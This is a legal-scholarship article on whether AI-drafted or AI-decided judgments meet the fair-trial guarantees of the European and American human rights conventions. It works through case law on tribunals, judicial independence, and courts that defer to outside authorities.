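# Artificial intelligence in judging and the right to a competent, independent judge

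## The right to a court in two treaties, and what delegating a judge's reasoning to AI can mean

The right to a court entitles a person to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when the state accuses them of a crime or when their legal rights are in dispute. Many constitutions contain some version of it. Two regional treaties, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (Article 6) and the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 (Article 8), also guarantee it, and each has an international court that can hold states to it. Their drafters presumably took for granted that judges would be human.

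Courts use artificial intelligence to transcribe hearings, sort appeals and search case law, and some judges have gone further. In Chile, Miranda Lozano (2026), in *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva*, reported that a chatbot's reply had been copied word for word into nine rulings of different courts. The title quotes such a reply and means "here you have the considerations and the operative part", that is, the reasons and the result. Whether the parties in those cases got the hearing that the American Convention guarantees depends on the treaty's wording, how an international court applies it, and exactly what the judges delegated.

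### The two texts

Article 6(1) of the European Convention applies when someone's "civil rights and obligations" or a "criminal charge" against them is at stake. It guarantees a "fair and public hearing" within a reasonable time by an "independent and impartial ...". Article 8(1) of the American Convention gives the right to a hearing "with due guarantees" and without unreasonable delay, by a tribunal that is "competent, independent, and impartial" and was "previously established by law". In both systems, a tribunal is a body that makes binding decisions on disputes, under rules of law and after a set procedure.

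"Competent" and "previously" appear only in the American Convention. "Competent" primarily means having jurisdiction, the legal power to hear this kind of case. "Previously" means that the law must have designated the court before the case arose, so that a government cannot set one up for a defendant it has already picked. Latin American lawyers call this the guarantee of the natural judge. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention, provides some of the same protection by reading "established by law" to cover the composition of the bench in each case as well as the existence of the court. The difference in wording therefore matters less than it seems for human judges. It could matter more for software, because a litigant under the American Convention can ask directly which law gave the system power to decide such cases, and when. The Spanish version of Article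 8(1) also has "juez o tribunal" (judge or tribunal) where the English has only "tribunal".

The American Convention's guarantee covers more of public administration than the European Convention's. Article 8(1) of the American Convention applies to rights and obligations "of a civil, labor, fiscal, or any other nature". The word "civil" in Article 6 of the European Convention is narrower. The Strasbourg Court held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that Article 6 does not cover the expulsion of foreigners, and in *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001) that it does not cover ordinary tax disputes. A person who objects to an AI-written deportation ruling could therefore invoke the fair-trial article under the American Convention, but would have to rely on a different article under the European Convention.

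The European treaty gives the right to a court to more parties than the American one does. The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* defines "person" as every human being, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies that treaty, confirmed in a 2016 advisory opinion that companies do not hold its rights. Companies can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, and some have won. Both articles also list further rights for people accused of crimes. The American list includes an appeal to a higher court, which the European system grants in a separate protocol that some states have not ratified.

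### How the two courts review a case

Any person, group or non-governmental organisation can apply to the Strasbourg Court as the victim of a violation by one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The respondent is always the state, not the judge or the company that sold the software. Applicants must first use up the remedies at home and then apply within four months of the final decision. The ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026) puts the number of pending cases at around 53,450. Single judges reject plainly inadmissible applications. The registry, the Court's permanent staff, counted 22,210 such decisions in 2024, according to *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (Fikfak, Pettiti and colleagues, 2026), a set of talks to a Council of Europe drafting group.

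For the cases that survive, the usual test under Article 6 is whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. The Council of Europe summarises the leading judgment, *Ibrahim and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2016), as holding that fairness depends on the circumstances of each case rather than on a single fixed rule. The test is flexible because procedure differs a great deal across 46 countries and a later stage can sometimes repair a defect at an earlier one. The Court can apply only the Convention, so it does not act as a further court of appeal on national law. It also leaves the finding of facts to the national courts, which heard the witnesses. An invented precedent in a judgment is therefore, by itself, a mistake of national law, and the applicant has to show that it made the proceedings unfair.

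*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) shows how the Court has applied this balance in a case involving software. Prosecutors had used an electronic search system to sift a vast amount of bank data, and the defence could not run its own searches. The Court held that refusing the defence further searches of the data that investigators had tagged raised an issue in principle, but it found no violation, partly because the accused had never formally asked a court for access. The Article 6 requirement of an independent and impartial tribunal is not subject to this balance. In *Çıraklar v. Turkey* (1998), the Court held that a court lacking independence and impartiality cannot guarantee a fair trial, however well the rest of the hearing went. An applicant who can frame a complaint about AI as a complaint about the tribunal itself would therefore be in a much stronger position than one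 who complains of a bad judgment.

When the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation, its judgment binds the state, and it can award money. A committee of the member states' governments supervises compliance. The Court does not quash the national judgment, and whether the case reopens depends largely on national law, so a person convicted on a chatbot's reasoning could win there and remain convicted. In *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2)* (2017), the Court accepted the Portuguese Supreme Court's refusal to reopen a conviction after the Court had found the trial unfair.

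In the Americas, individuals cannot take a case directly to the Inter-American Court in San José. Any person or group, not only the victim, may petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which examines the petition and may refer the case to the Court if the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Chile has accepted it, but the United States and Canada have not ratified the treaty. The Inter-American Court likewise declines to act as a further appeal on facts and national law, but it orders broader remedies. In *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004), it ordered the state to nullify a journalist's conviction for defamation. The Court also monitors compliance itself.

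### How a language model writes, and how it invents a precedent

A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next piece and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. Further training steers it towards useful answers. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process does not look anything up. A legal citation has a fixed form: two names, a year, perhaps a paragraph number. A request for authority on some point makes text of that form very probable, whether or not a suitable case exists, and the model generates the names and numbers by the same calculation as everything else. An invented case therefore reads as smoothly as a real one. Developers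 can connect the model to a database so that it retrieves real judgments first, which helps, but the model still describes what the judgment held and may get that wrong.

Fikfak, a professor of human rights law, told the drafting group that research tools from two large legal publishers gave such false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. That range comes from 2024 tests and probably overstates the rate in current products. Her other point, that errors are more frequent where there is little case law to learn from, should hold for longer. On some articles, such as the ban on slavery and forced labour, the Strasbourg Court has decided only a handful of cases.

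In November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years over observations she had drafted with AI. According to the Court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), they contained non-existent cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted the point she cited them for. A quick search of HUDOC, the Court's public database, would have exposed many of these errors. The decision concerns a lawyer's duties, but judges have made the same mistake. Cuarto Poder's *Los jueces y la IA*, a Mexican newspaper column, mentions rulings in Colombia and India that did not stand after non-existent citations were discovered.

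### Six uses of AI in judging

Judges can use AI at very different points in their work, and an argument about one use often fails for another. Most uses fall into six types, ordered here from the least the judge gives up to the most.

1. Clerical work. Software transcribes a hearing, translates a document or removes names before publication. The Strasbourg Court's translators have been testing a neural translation program since 2022. It drafts quickly and still renders concepts from the case law imprecisely, so a translator corrects the result.
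2. Legal research and summaries of the file. The model finds precedents or condenses the papers, and the judge works from what it returns.
3. Drafting reasons after the judge has decided. The judge knows the result and the grounds, and has the model write them up.
4. Assessing evidence or proposing an outcome before the judge has decided. In 2025 a federal civil court in Mexico used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to calculate a guarantee, as Cuarto Poder reports.
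5. Deciding, with a judge who signs. The model settles the result, and the judge adopts it without working through the case.
6. Deciding alone, with no judge in the individual case.

The first two uses normally count as assistance because the judge still settles the facts, the law, the outcome and the reasons. The last two are delegation because something other than the judge settles them. The uses in between are the hardest to classify. Under use 3, a judge who has worked out the grounds and wants better prose delegates very little, but a judge who has only a hunch and asks the model to find grounds for it has let the model settle the reasons. Under use 4, the judge formally keeps the decision but sees a proposal before forming a view. Fikfak warns that people then tend either to approve the machine's recommendation without checking it or to dismiss it out of hand.

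The signed judgment may look the same under uses 3, 4 and 5. In the Chilean rulings, for example, the pasted chatbot reply offers both the reasons and the result. The judge could have dictated the result a minute earlier, or uploaded the file and asked for a judgment.

Other classifications have only two categories. Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, a report for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, separates administrative uses from those that directly affect judicial decisions. Spain's judicial council issued an instruction on AI in 2026, and Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin of a Spanish judges' association, similarly separate support tools from uses incompatible with judging. They worry chiefly that a judge may drift from one to the other without noticing. A two-way division has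 trouble capturing that drift, and also has trouble with tools that seem clerical but can affect a decision. Machine translation, for example, tends to flatten the emotional language in which applicants describe the facts, and the facts often decide a human rights complaint.

The type of technology is also a poor guide to how much of the reasoning a judge has delegated. For repetitive cases, the Strasbourg Court uses modules that take a staff lawyer's entries, calculate the compensation and generate the text of the decision. They produced 10,412 judgments and decisions in 2024. The registry classifies them as automation because they follow fixed rules and do not learn. If a lawyer and a judge examined each complaint before the module generated the text, this would be use 3. If they only passed on its output, it would be use 5, even though no language model was involved.

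Scholars disagree about how far along the list a court may go. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer accept that international human rights courts may use tools whose recommendations a human is free to reject, but they rule out fully automated decisions. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, asks whether Article 6 contains a right to a human judge at all, and bases the argument for one on human dignity.

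### Where authority stands

As of December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on a complaint about an AI-written judgment or notified a government of one. The absence of a ruling is fairly certain for Strasbourg. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of its key judgments on technology concerned artificial intelligence as such, and the registry repeated the point in May 2026. The absence of a notified complaint is less certain, because the Court publishes the complaints it has sent to governments in HUDOC, among a great many others, and one about a chatbot could go unnoticed there.

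The nearest thing to a map is a paper that the registry prepared for the Court's judicial seminar of 2025, the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It does not bind the Court, and the registry states that it does not prejudge any future case on AI. Under Article 6 it collects existing judgments on five subjects:

- Access to a court. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022) the French courts insisted on electronic filing through a form that had no suitable entry for the applicant's claim. The Court found a violation.
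- Disclosure of evidence, where the Icelandic case belongs. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) a conviction rested decisively on data from a messaging application to which the accused never had full access, and the Court found a violation.
- Immediacy, the principle that the judge who decides should have heard the witnesses. The Court found violations in *Cutean v. Romania* (2014), where none of the original judges who heard the evidence stayed to decide the case, and in *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), where judges who had not sat at the trial wrote the reasons.
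- Bias. In *Paraskeva Todorova v. Bulgaria* (2010) a court refused to suspend a Roma woman's sentence for reasons tied to her ethnic origin.
- Reasons. Courts must give a specific reply to the arguments that decide the case.

Only the two immediacy cases come close to addressing who did the judge's reasoning, and in both the substitute was another judge. The list has no heading for independence or for a tribunal established by law, the Article 6 requirements whose breach a fair hearing cannot remedy.

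The Strasbourg Court also has a policy on its own use of AI, under which AI must assist judicial decision-making and not replace it. The policy binds the Court's staff as a matter of internal management. *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026) records that the Court's President, Mattias Guyomar, called for human-centred judicial safeguards in a speech on 20 November 2026. The policy and the speech suggest that the judges favour a central role for humans in judging, but neither interprets Article 6 for anyone outside the Court.

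The Inter-American system has so far worked on setting standards for AI. The Commission held a regional hearing on AI and human rights at its 192nd session. The digital rights group TEDIC, which published *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, took part. The Commission's rapporteur for freedom of expression has been gathering submissions on AI, including CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026). Neither the hearing nor the call for submissions is specifically about judges who use chatbots.

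This delay follows from how both systems work. Bårdsen expects Convention cases on AI to emerge only after states have made and applied their own rules, and expects the Court to build step by step on its existing case law. A party to one of the nine Chilean rulings would have to exhaust the remedies in Chile, petition the Commission, and wait for it to refer the case, which usually takes years. National courts have moved sooner. The most prominent is Colombia's Constitutional Court, which addressed a judge's use of ChatGPT in its judgment T-323 of 2024. Palacios Valencia (2026) counts the court among the pioneers in limiting AI in judging.

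## Must a tribunal consist of human beings?

Both treaties promise a tribunal, but neither text states that its members must be human. Colombia's Constitutional Court has held that the natural judge is a human being, but it was applying Colombian law. If a state let software alone decide some class of cases, a losing party could argue under either treaty that no tribunal had heard the case. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the two international courts mean by "tribunal".

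### The definition in *Belilos*

In 1981 the Police Board of Lausanne fined Marlène Belilos over an unauthorised demonstration. The Board had a single member, a lawyer from police headquarters, and no higher court could fully re-examine his findings of fact. The European Court of Human Rights still uses the definition of a tribunal given in her case, *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988): a body with a judicial function that decides the disputes assigned to it under rules of law and by a set procedure. Swiss law called the Board a "municipal authority", which the Court treated as an important but not decisive indication of whether it was a tribunal.

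This definition does not refer to human beings, and software could plausibly meet it. If a statute gave a system the power to decide claims for unpaid invoices, the system would have a defined competence, apply rules of law and follow a fixed procedure. Zaradkiewicz (2026), in *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial*, notes that Germany already allows its courts to process applications for payment orders by machine. That is a weak precedent, though, because the procedure is for claims the debtor does not dispute.

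The Court's definition also includes requirements on impartiality, procedural guarantees, the duration of members' terms of office, and independence, especially from the executive. Software does not hold office for a term. A government could reply that fixed terms exist to stop ministers from removing judges whose rulings they dislike. A statute could protect software in the same way, by fixing how long a version stays in use and who may change or withdraw it. Zaradkiewicz quotes Anna Bernzen's remark that a machine draws no salary and cannot retire, "but it can be switched off". He also quotes Lydia Wolff, a German scholar, who argues that only the legislature should be able to activate such a system or take it out of service.

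The Court applied these requirements strictly in *Belilos*. The Board's member served a four-year term and took no orders when deciding cases, and nobody had questioned his personal impartiality. The Court still found a violation, because he could return to other duties in the administration and an ordinary citizen would tend to see him as a policeman loyal to his superiors and colleagues. A ministry that ran an AI judge would face much the same objection whenever the government was a party. *Belilos* leaves open whether "members" is a requirement or only describes the tribunals that existed in 1988.

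### Judges chosen on merit

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights came closer to an answer in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020). An independent committee had picked the fifteen best candidates for Iceland's new Court of Appeal, but the Minister of Justice replaced four of them without giving adequate reasons. Parliament then approved the whole list in one vote, although the law required a separate vote on each name. One of the minister's four replacements sat on the bench that heard Ástráðsson's criminal appeal. The Grand Chamber held that this had denied him a tribunal established by law.

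The Grand Chamber added to the definition in *Belilos*, holding that the very notion of a tribunal implies judges selected on merit, who have both technical competence and moral integrity. It described independence partly as a state of mind, in which moral integrity keeps a judge from yielding to outside pressure. The international texts it relied on included United Nations principles requiring judges to be "individuals of integrity and ability".

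Read literally, these passages exclude software. A system can pass an examination in law, but moral integrity is a quality of character, and states look for it in a candidate's past conduct. However, the case did not raise the question of whether a judge must be human, and the Court was concerned with ministers who appoint the wrong people. The Court also explained that selection on merit is meant to secure the capacity to deliver justice, public confidence, and the judge's personal independence. A government could argue that rigorous testing secures the capacity, that technical safeguards secure the independence, and that public confidence can change. It would still have to persuade the Court that something else can replace a quality the Court has called inherent in the notion of a tribunal.

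The judgment also contains a three-step test for irregular appointments. The state must have manifestly breached its own law, and the breach must concern a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure rather than a technicality. The Court then considers whether the national courts properly reviewed the consequences of the breach for the applicant's Convention rights. The Grand Chamber designed the test for human appointees, but a court could apply it to an AI judge, and the result would depend heavily on whether a statute authorised the system.

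If the president of an overloaded court let a commercial system decide small claims while the code of procedure still assigned them to judges, the breach would be both manifest and fundamental. The Grand Chamber's examples of a fundamental breach include appointing a person who does not meet the eligibility criteria, and software has neither a law degree nor an appointment. Older cases support this conclusion. In *Ezgeta v. Croatia* (2017), the Strasbourg Court found a violation where a court administrator had conducted proceedings without authority under national law. Under the third step, the state could avoid a violation only if a higher national court annulled the ruling. It would not be enough for that court to review the ruling and find it correct. Iceland's Supreme Court had reasoned in a similar way when it held that Ástráðsson had received a fair trial from impartial judges despite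 the flawed appointments. The Grand Chamber answered that this did not address whether the flaws themselves had denied him a tribunal established by law.

If parliament passed an act giving an AI system jurisdiction over claims of up to 7,000 euros, there would be no breach of national law at the first step of the test. (Zaradkiewicz cites an Estonian plan with that limit, though Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge.) But the Grand Chamber recognised that a procedure that complies with national rules can still produce results incompatible with the purpose of the right. In that case, the Court continues to the remaining steps.

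That purpose is to have parliament's law, rather than executive discretion, govern how the courts are organised. An act that let the ministry choose, retrain and update the system would probably fail at the second step, because any update could change how the court decides cases without parliament having a say. An act that fixed the version and the tests it must pass, and put an independent body in charge of changes, would have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The third step would then depend on whether the national courts could review the act itself for compatibility with the Convention, which only some can do.

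The Grand Chamber analysed "tribunal", "established" and "by law" as separate elements, and the requirement that judges be chosen on merit is part of the "tribunal" element. A careful statute can satisfy the other two, but it cannot make an AI system a judge of competence and integrity if the Court understands those words to describe a person.

### Faceless judges

The closest Inter-American authority, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Castillo Petruzzi et al. Case* (1999), concerns anonymous human judges. Peruvian military courts had convicted four Chileans of treason, which carried life imprisonment. Under a 1992 decree, the judges kept their identities secret and did not sign their judgments. In another case, Peru told the Court that it could not summon a naval judge as a witness because it had only a code number for him, not his name.

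The Court found a violation of Article 8(1) on several grounds. Peru had taken civilians away from the ordinary courts, and the armed forces were fighting the very groups whose alleged members they were judging. The Court held that defendants tried by faceless judges cannot assess the judges' competence, because they do not know who is judging them. Peruvian law also ruled out recusal, the removal of a judge from a case because of possible bias.

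An openly installed AI system would not be faceless in this sense. The state could publish its name, version and test results, and the parties might then know more about its record than they know about most human judges. Recusal would be harder, because a colleague can replace a human judge whom a party successfully challenges, but a single system might hear every case of a certain kind. A ground for challenge such as a bias against tenants would then disqualify the system from all tenancy cases at once, and the state would need human judges or a different system in reserve. *Castillo Petruzzi* is therefore a stronger precedent against undisclosed use, where a chatbot produces the ruling and the parties know only the judge who signed it, than against open use.

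### The argument for an implied right to a human judge

Several scholars argue that the treaties already contain a right to a human judge, although no article mentions one. Some of their premises are considerably stronger than others.

One argument for requiring human judges is historical. Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human being"), argues that the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights took human judges for granted in 1950 and so left the requirement unstated. That is surely true, but they presumably also assumed that everyone would be in the same room, and the Strasbourg Court has accepted hearings by video link. The drafters' assumption becomes a guarantee only if some purpose of Article 6 depends on it.

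The purpose these scholars cite most often is the hearing itself. A tribunal has to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly, a duty that Górski (2023) calls "due consideration" in *Why a Human Court?*. He argues that AI cannot fulfil it. In his view, AI cannot tell how much exaggeration a society currently tolerates in public criticism, a question that decides many free-speech cases. It also struggles to weigh evidence whose relevance nobody could have determined in advance, and it cannot judge when courts should step in because a government is failing. He makes an exception for simple claims such as undisputed invoices.

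Górski tied his conclusion to the AI of 2023, and it is less convincing now that language models handle open-ended evidence and social context far better than the systems he had in mind. Researchers have also begun to measure how these models perform as judges. If the right to a human judge depends on what machines cannot do, it weakens as they improve. Zaradkiewicz, a judge of Poland's Supreme Court, tries to give the requirement of a human judge a firmer basis. He argues that the parties must be understood and feel understood, which takes a judge who engages with their reasoning. Yet he also writes that a human is needed for the ability to analyse information, reason logically and verify one's own decision, not for any physical characteristics. On that view, the requirement again depends on machines lacking those abilities.

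Zaradkiewicz also relies on democratic legitimacy. Judges exercise public power and need at least an indirect mandate from the people, usually through appointment by a president or parliament. He finds it hard to imagine a machine with such a mandate, though he admits it is possible in theory. Giving a machine one may even be fairly easy, because a system that parliament approved by name would have a shorter chain of legitimacy than many judges. In any case, the Strasbourg Court has repeatedly held that the Convention does not impose any theoretical model of the separation of powers.

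Scholars disagree about whether an AI judge could be independent. Górski defines independence as freedom from interference and argues that, with proper safeguards, an AI judge need do no worse than a human one, who is also "programmed" by legal knowledge, background and prejudice. Farooqui wrongly cites him for the view that an algorithmic court could never be truly independent. Zaradkiewicz contends that independence is indivisible, so a machine's result may not bind a judge even if the judge wants it to. That is a good argument against making human judges follow software, but it has much less force against software that decides alone, because nobody then shares the decision.

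Farooqui stresses accountability, pointing out that human judges must explain their decisions and that the state can punish or dismiss them for misconduct. But most judicial errors never lead to discipline. The usual remedy is an appeal, which a state could also allow against an AI ruling. With an AI judge, there would be no one to punish for corruption or gross neglect. Such punishment matters for deterrence but does little for the party who lost the case.

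The premise of human dignity does not depend on how well machines perform. Lefley treats dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation, as a principle for interpreting Article 6. On this reading, a person whom no human being has heard or judged is wronged even if the result is right. The principle has some support in the case law, since the Strasbourg Court has called respect for human dignity part of the very essence of the Convention. However, the Court has mostly used it in cases about ill-treatment, and it is more persuasive for a prison sentence than for a parking fine. The right to a tribunal does not vary in that way. Belilos had been fined 120 Swiss francs, and the Court held that she was entitled to a real tribunal.

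### The functional reply

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, gave the classic statement of the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), an essay about American courts. He proposed assessing a system by its output, whatever the process behind it. Expert evaluators would compare its work with that of human judges without knowing which was which. If it did at least as well as the average judge, the fact that it was a machine would be no reason to reject it.

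This view has real attractions. The treaties exist to protect litigants, many of whom wait years for a judgment although both articles guarantee one within a reasonable time. Human judges tire and have prejudices. They are also opaque, since no party can read a judge's mind. Zaradkiewicz grants that algorithms do not get headaches, and that nobody can take one aside before the trial to remind it of an old friendship. (He adds that they can absorb bias from their data.)

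Farooqui calls the possibility of AI becoming better than human judges unreal. If it did happen, he would still keep a human in final authority, as a largely symbolic formality that preserves trust and might catch a rare disaster. But a judge whose approval is symbolic has not heard the parties, and hearing them was supposed to be what made human judges necessary.

The case law is a bigger problem for Volokh's position, at least if that position is applied to the treaties unchanged. In *Belilos* the Court did not ask whether Belilos deserved the fine. In *Castillo Petruzzi* the Inter-American Court of Human Rights expressly declined to consider whether the four Chileans were guilty. In *Ástráðsson* an otherwise fair trial did not cure the unlawful appointment. Neither court treats a good decision as proof that a tribunal made it, and a party is entitled to a tribunal as well as to the result.

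A more careful functionalist could accept this and argue that software need only serve the purpose of each institutional guarantee. Protected versions could replace terms of office, published tests could replace merit selection, and a reserve system could handle recusals. Apart from the passages on moral integrity, little in the case law rules this out. Wolff makes the best objection, which holds even if a system decides every case better than the average judge. A judiciary consists of many people who disagree and correct one another. One system deciding all the cases would settle contested social values for a whole country, and a fault in it could leave everyone without a court on the same day. Running several separate systems would reduce the danger, but they might well share training data and errors.

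### What a living instrument can do

The Strasbourg Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument", which it reads in the light of present-day conditions. Górski quotes *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), a case about same-sex couples, for the principle that something normal when states drafted the Convention may later prove incompatible with it. The Court can therefore spell out requirements that the text does not state. However, in *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (1986), it refused to find a right to divorce in the Convention because the drafters had deliberately left it out. That precedent would not block a right to a human judge, since the drafters never considered non-human judges.

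Much would depend on what states do. In *Ástráðsson* the Court surveyed forty of them, found that nineteen read "established by law" as clearly covering the appointment of judges, and called this a considerable consensus. A survey today would probably show clearer support for requiring human judges. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, reserves the final decision to humans. Farooqui quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges, as saying that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. Some of this support is ambiguous. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe has urged legislators to guarantee a right to a human judge, and Farooqui himself suggests a new protocol to the Convention, but neither step would be needed if Article 6 plainly contained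 the right.

A right that rests on consensus can weaken if that consensus changes. If half of Europe had automated small-claims courts in twenty years, a government could use the living instrument doctrine to argue that "tribunal" now includes them, and that a judgment in a week protects people better than one in three years. The Court usually invokes the doctrine to raise protection, so it would have to decide whether a human judge is part of the protection or only one way of providing it, a question the doctrine does not settle.

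The American Convention gives a litigant more text to rely on than the European Convention. Its Article 11 recognises everyone's dignity. Article 29 forbids any interpretation that excludes guarantees inherent in the human personality or derived from representative democracy, which fits both Lefley's argument from dignity and Zaradkiewicz's from democratic legitimacy. The Inter-American Court, like the European Court, reads its treaty as a living instrument. Given the additional text, it seems more likely than the European Court to declare a right to a human judge outright. The European Court could decide a first case more narrowly, by holding that the system before it did not consist of judges in the sense of *Ástráðsson*.

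## When a decision stops being the judge's own

A court staffed entirely by human judges can still fail to qualify as a tribunal if someone else decides the case for them. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 6 in four such judgments between 1994 and 2003. In each case, a government authority had the final say on a question before a national court, or could have had it. None of the cases involved a computer, but in them the Court distinguished a judge who takes advice from one who hands the question over, without deciding whether the advice was right.

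### A judgment that a minister could set aside

Cornelis van de Hurk, a Dutch dairy farmer, wanted a larger milk quota. The rules allowed this for farmers who had committed to expanding before quotas arrived in 1984, provided they had invested at least 100,000 guilders in extra stands for their cows. The Minister of Agriculture refused, and in 1989 the Industrial Appeals Tribunal dismissed the farmer's appeal because it put the relevant investment at 79,200 guilders. The tribunal's judges held office for life, and their rulings could not be appealed. But under the tribunal's founding act the Crown, in practice the responsible minister, could decide that a judgment should not be followed if its consequences were contrary to the general interest.

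In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights considered a minister's power to set aside a tribunal's rulings. No minister had ever used the power, and the Minister of Justice had suggested that it was a dead letter. Van de Hurk argued that it influenced the tribunal anyway, since only about 2 per cent of the farmers' quota appeals had succeeded. The Court found nothing to support that claim, but it still found a violation of Article 6, by six votes to three. It held that the power to give a binding decision, which no non-judicial authority may alter to an individual's detriment, is inherent in the notion of a tribunal. Article 6 promises that a tribunal will determine people's rights, and a minister who can set aside its rulings keeps part of that role.

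A law that let a ministry replace a judge's ruling with a software system's result would fail for the same reason, even if no official had yet used it. A case-management system would probably fail too if it blocked any judgment outside a recommended range until someone outside the judiciary approved it. Most judges who use AI work under no such rule. Their judgments bind the parties like any others, and any problem arises earlier, while the judge is still deciding the case.

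### Asking the minister for the answer

Morocco nationalised foreign-owned farmland in 1973 and agreed the next year to pay France a lump sum for the French owners. Pierre Beaumartin and his two sisters held ten of the 6,000 shares in a company that owned an estate there, and controlled another 5,959 through a French company. The compensation committee paid them only for the ten shares they held directly. When they challenged this, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found the agreement unclear about indirect shareholders and held that only the Minister for Foreign Affairs could interpret it. The minister replied that the agreement did not cover indirect shareholders. The Conseil d'État dismissed the family's case in 1989, stating that it was bound by his interpretation.

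In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the family's case had not been heard by an independent tribunal with full jurisdiction, meaning the power to examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute. The Conseil d'État had been obliged to ask the minister how to read the treaty and then to follow his answer, and the family could neither challenge that answer nor comment on the question. The government argued that the practice kept the reading of treaties consistent and drew on the best-informed source. The minister had checked with the diplomat who negotiated the agreement. Consistency and better information are also common arguments for AI in courts, but they did not help the government in this case.

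*Beaumartin* concerned the meaning of a legal text, which is plainly for judges to decide. Yamina Chevrol's case depended on something closer to a fact, namely whether Algeria was applying a 1962 declaration that made diplomas from each country valid in the other if students had earned them under the same conditions. Chevrol, a French citizen, had qualified as a doctor in Algeria in 1969. The French constitution gives a treaty priority over statutes only if the other state applies it too, and the foreign ministry told the Conseil d'État that Algeria had not done so. Chevrol then produced statements from Algerian authorities that they did recognise French medical degrees. The Conseil d'État held that it was not for the administrative courts to examine the point, and dismissed her case, relying on the ministry's view.

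In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a court may have to consult the foreign ministry, which is likely to know how another state applies a treaty. But by six votes to one, it faulted the Conseil d'État for relying entirely on the ministry's opinion "without subjecting that opinion to any criticism or discussion by the parties". By ignoring Chevrol's evidence, the Conseil d'État had voluntarily given up its power to examine facts that might have decided the case. The Court declined to guess who would have won if the Conseil d'État had looked at that evidence, and awarded Chevrol 17,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage.

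France had already changed its practice on treaty interpretation in 1990. Since then the Conseil d'État has been free to ask for the government's opinion but has not considered itself bound by it. A minister could give the same opinion under either practice, but under the newer one a party with a better argument can still win.

### A court that tied its own hands

French case law obliged the Conseil d'État to follow the minister, but no settled rule obliged the Schiedam District Court in the Netherlands to follow the provincial executive. This makes the Dutch case the most useful for thinking about AI. Terra Woningen, a property company, owned 288 flats in Maassluis on land raised with polluted silt from Rotterdam's docks. A tenant asked for a lower rent. Rent had to fall to the legal minimum if an official inspection had indicated soil pollution that seriously endangered public health or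 the environment. The provincial executive had decided after such an inspection that the area needed cleaning.

The company replied that the inspectors' own report did not describe a serious danger. According to the report, the extra chemicals were undesirable but, on current knowledge, would not cause noticeable or measurable harm, though young children might absorb more than the acceptable daily intake in bad conditions. The flat was on the third floor and had no garden. The district court declined to consider any of this. It stated that it should not review the province's decision, even indirectly by weighing the inspection's findings. It cut the monthly rent from 790.25 guilders to 399.75.

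Courts in Amsterdam and Zaandam had examined the inspection findings for themselves, while several other Dutch courts took the province's decision as conclusive. In *Terra Woningen B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by five votes to four, because the district court had "deprived itself of jurisdiction to examine facts which were crucial". The district court's own refusal to examine those facts was enough for the majority, which did not need to find that the province had interfered or that anyone had ordered the court to defer.

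The four dissenters thought that the majority had mistaken a ruling on Dutch law for a refusal to judge. Judge Martens, writing for them, argued that the district court had read the rent rules as making the province's decision the trigger, whether or not that decision was correct. He compared this to a rule that lowers the rent when the gas company refuses to supply a flat because it considers the pipes dangerous. A judge applying that rule need only establish that the company refused, without inspecting the pipes. Trechsel (1995), in *Terra Woningen B.V. v. the Netherlands, Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, had reached a similar result in the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did. In his view the judge was not bound by the province's assessment and had misread national law, a mistake that the Strasbourg institutions have no power to correct.

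### Weighing and deferring

*Beaumartin*, *Chevrol* and *Terra Woningen* together give a workable test. A court may ask someone who knows more than it does and agree with the answer, but it may not treat a point that matters to the outcome as closed because of where the answer came from. The sign that a judge weighed the answer is that opposing evidence or argument could still have changed the judge's mind, whereas a judge who deferred to it left such material unexamined.

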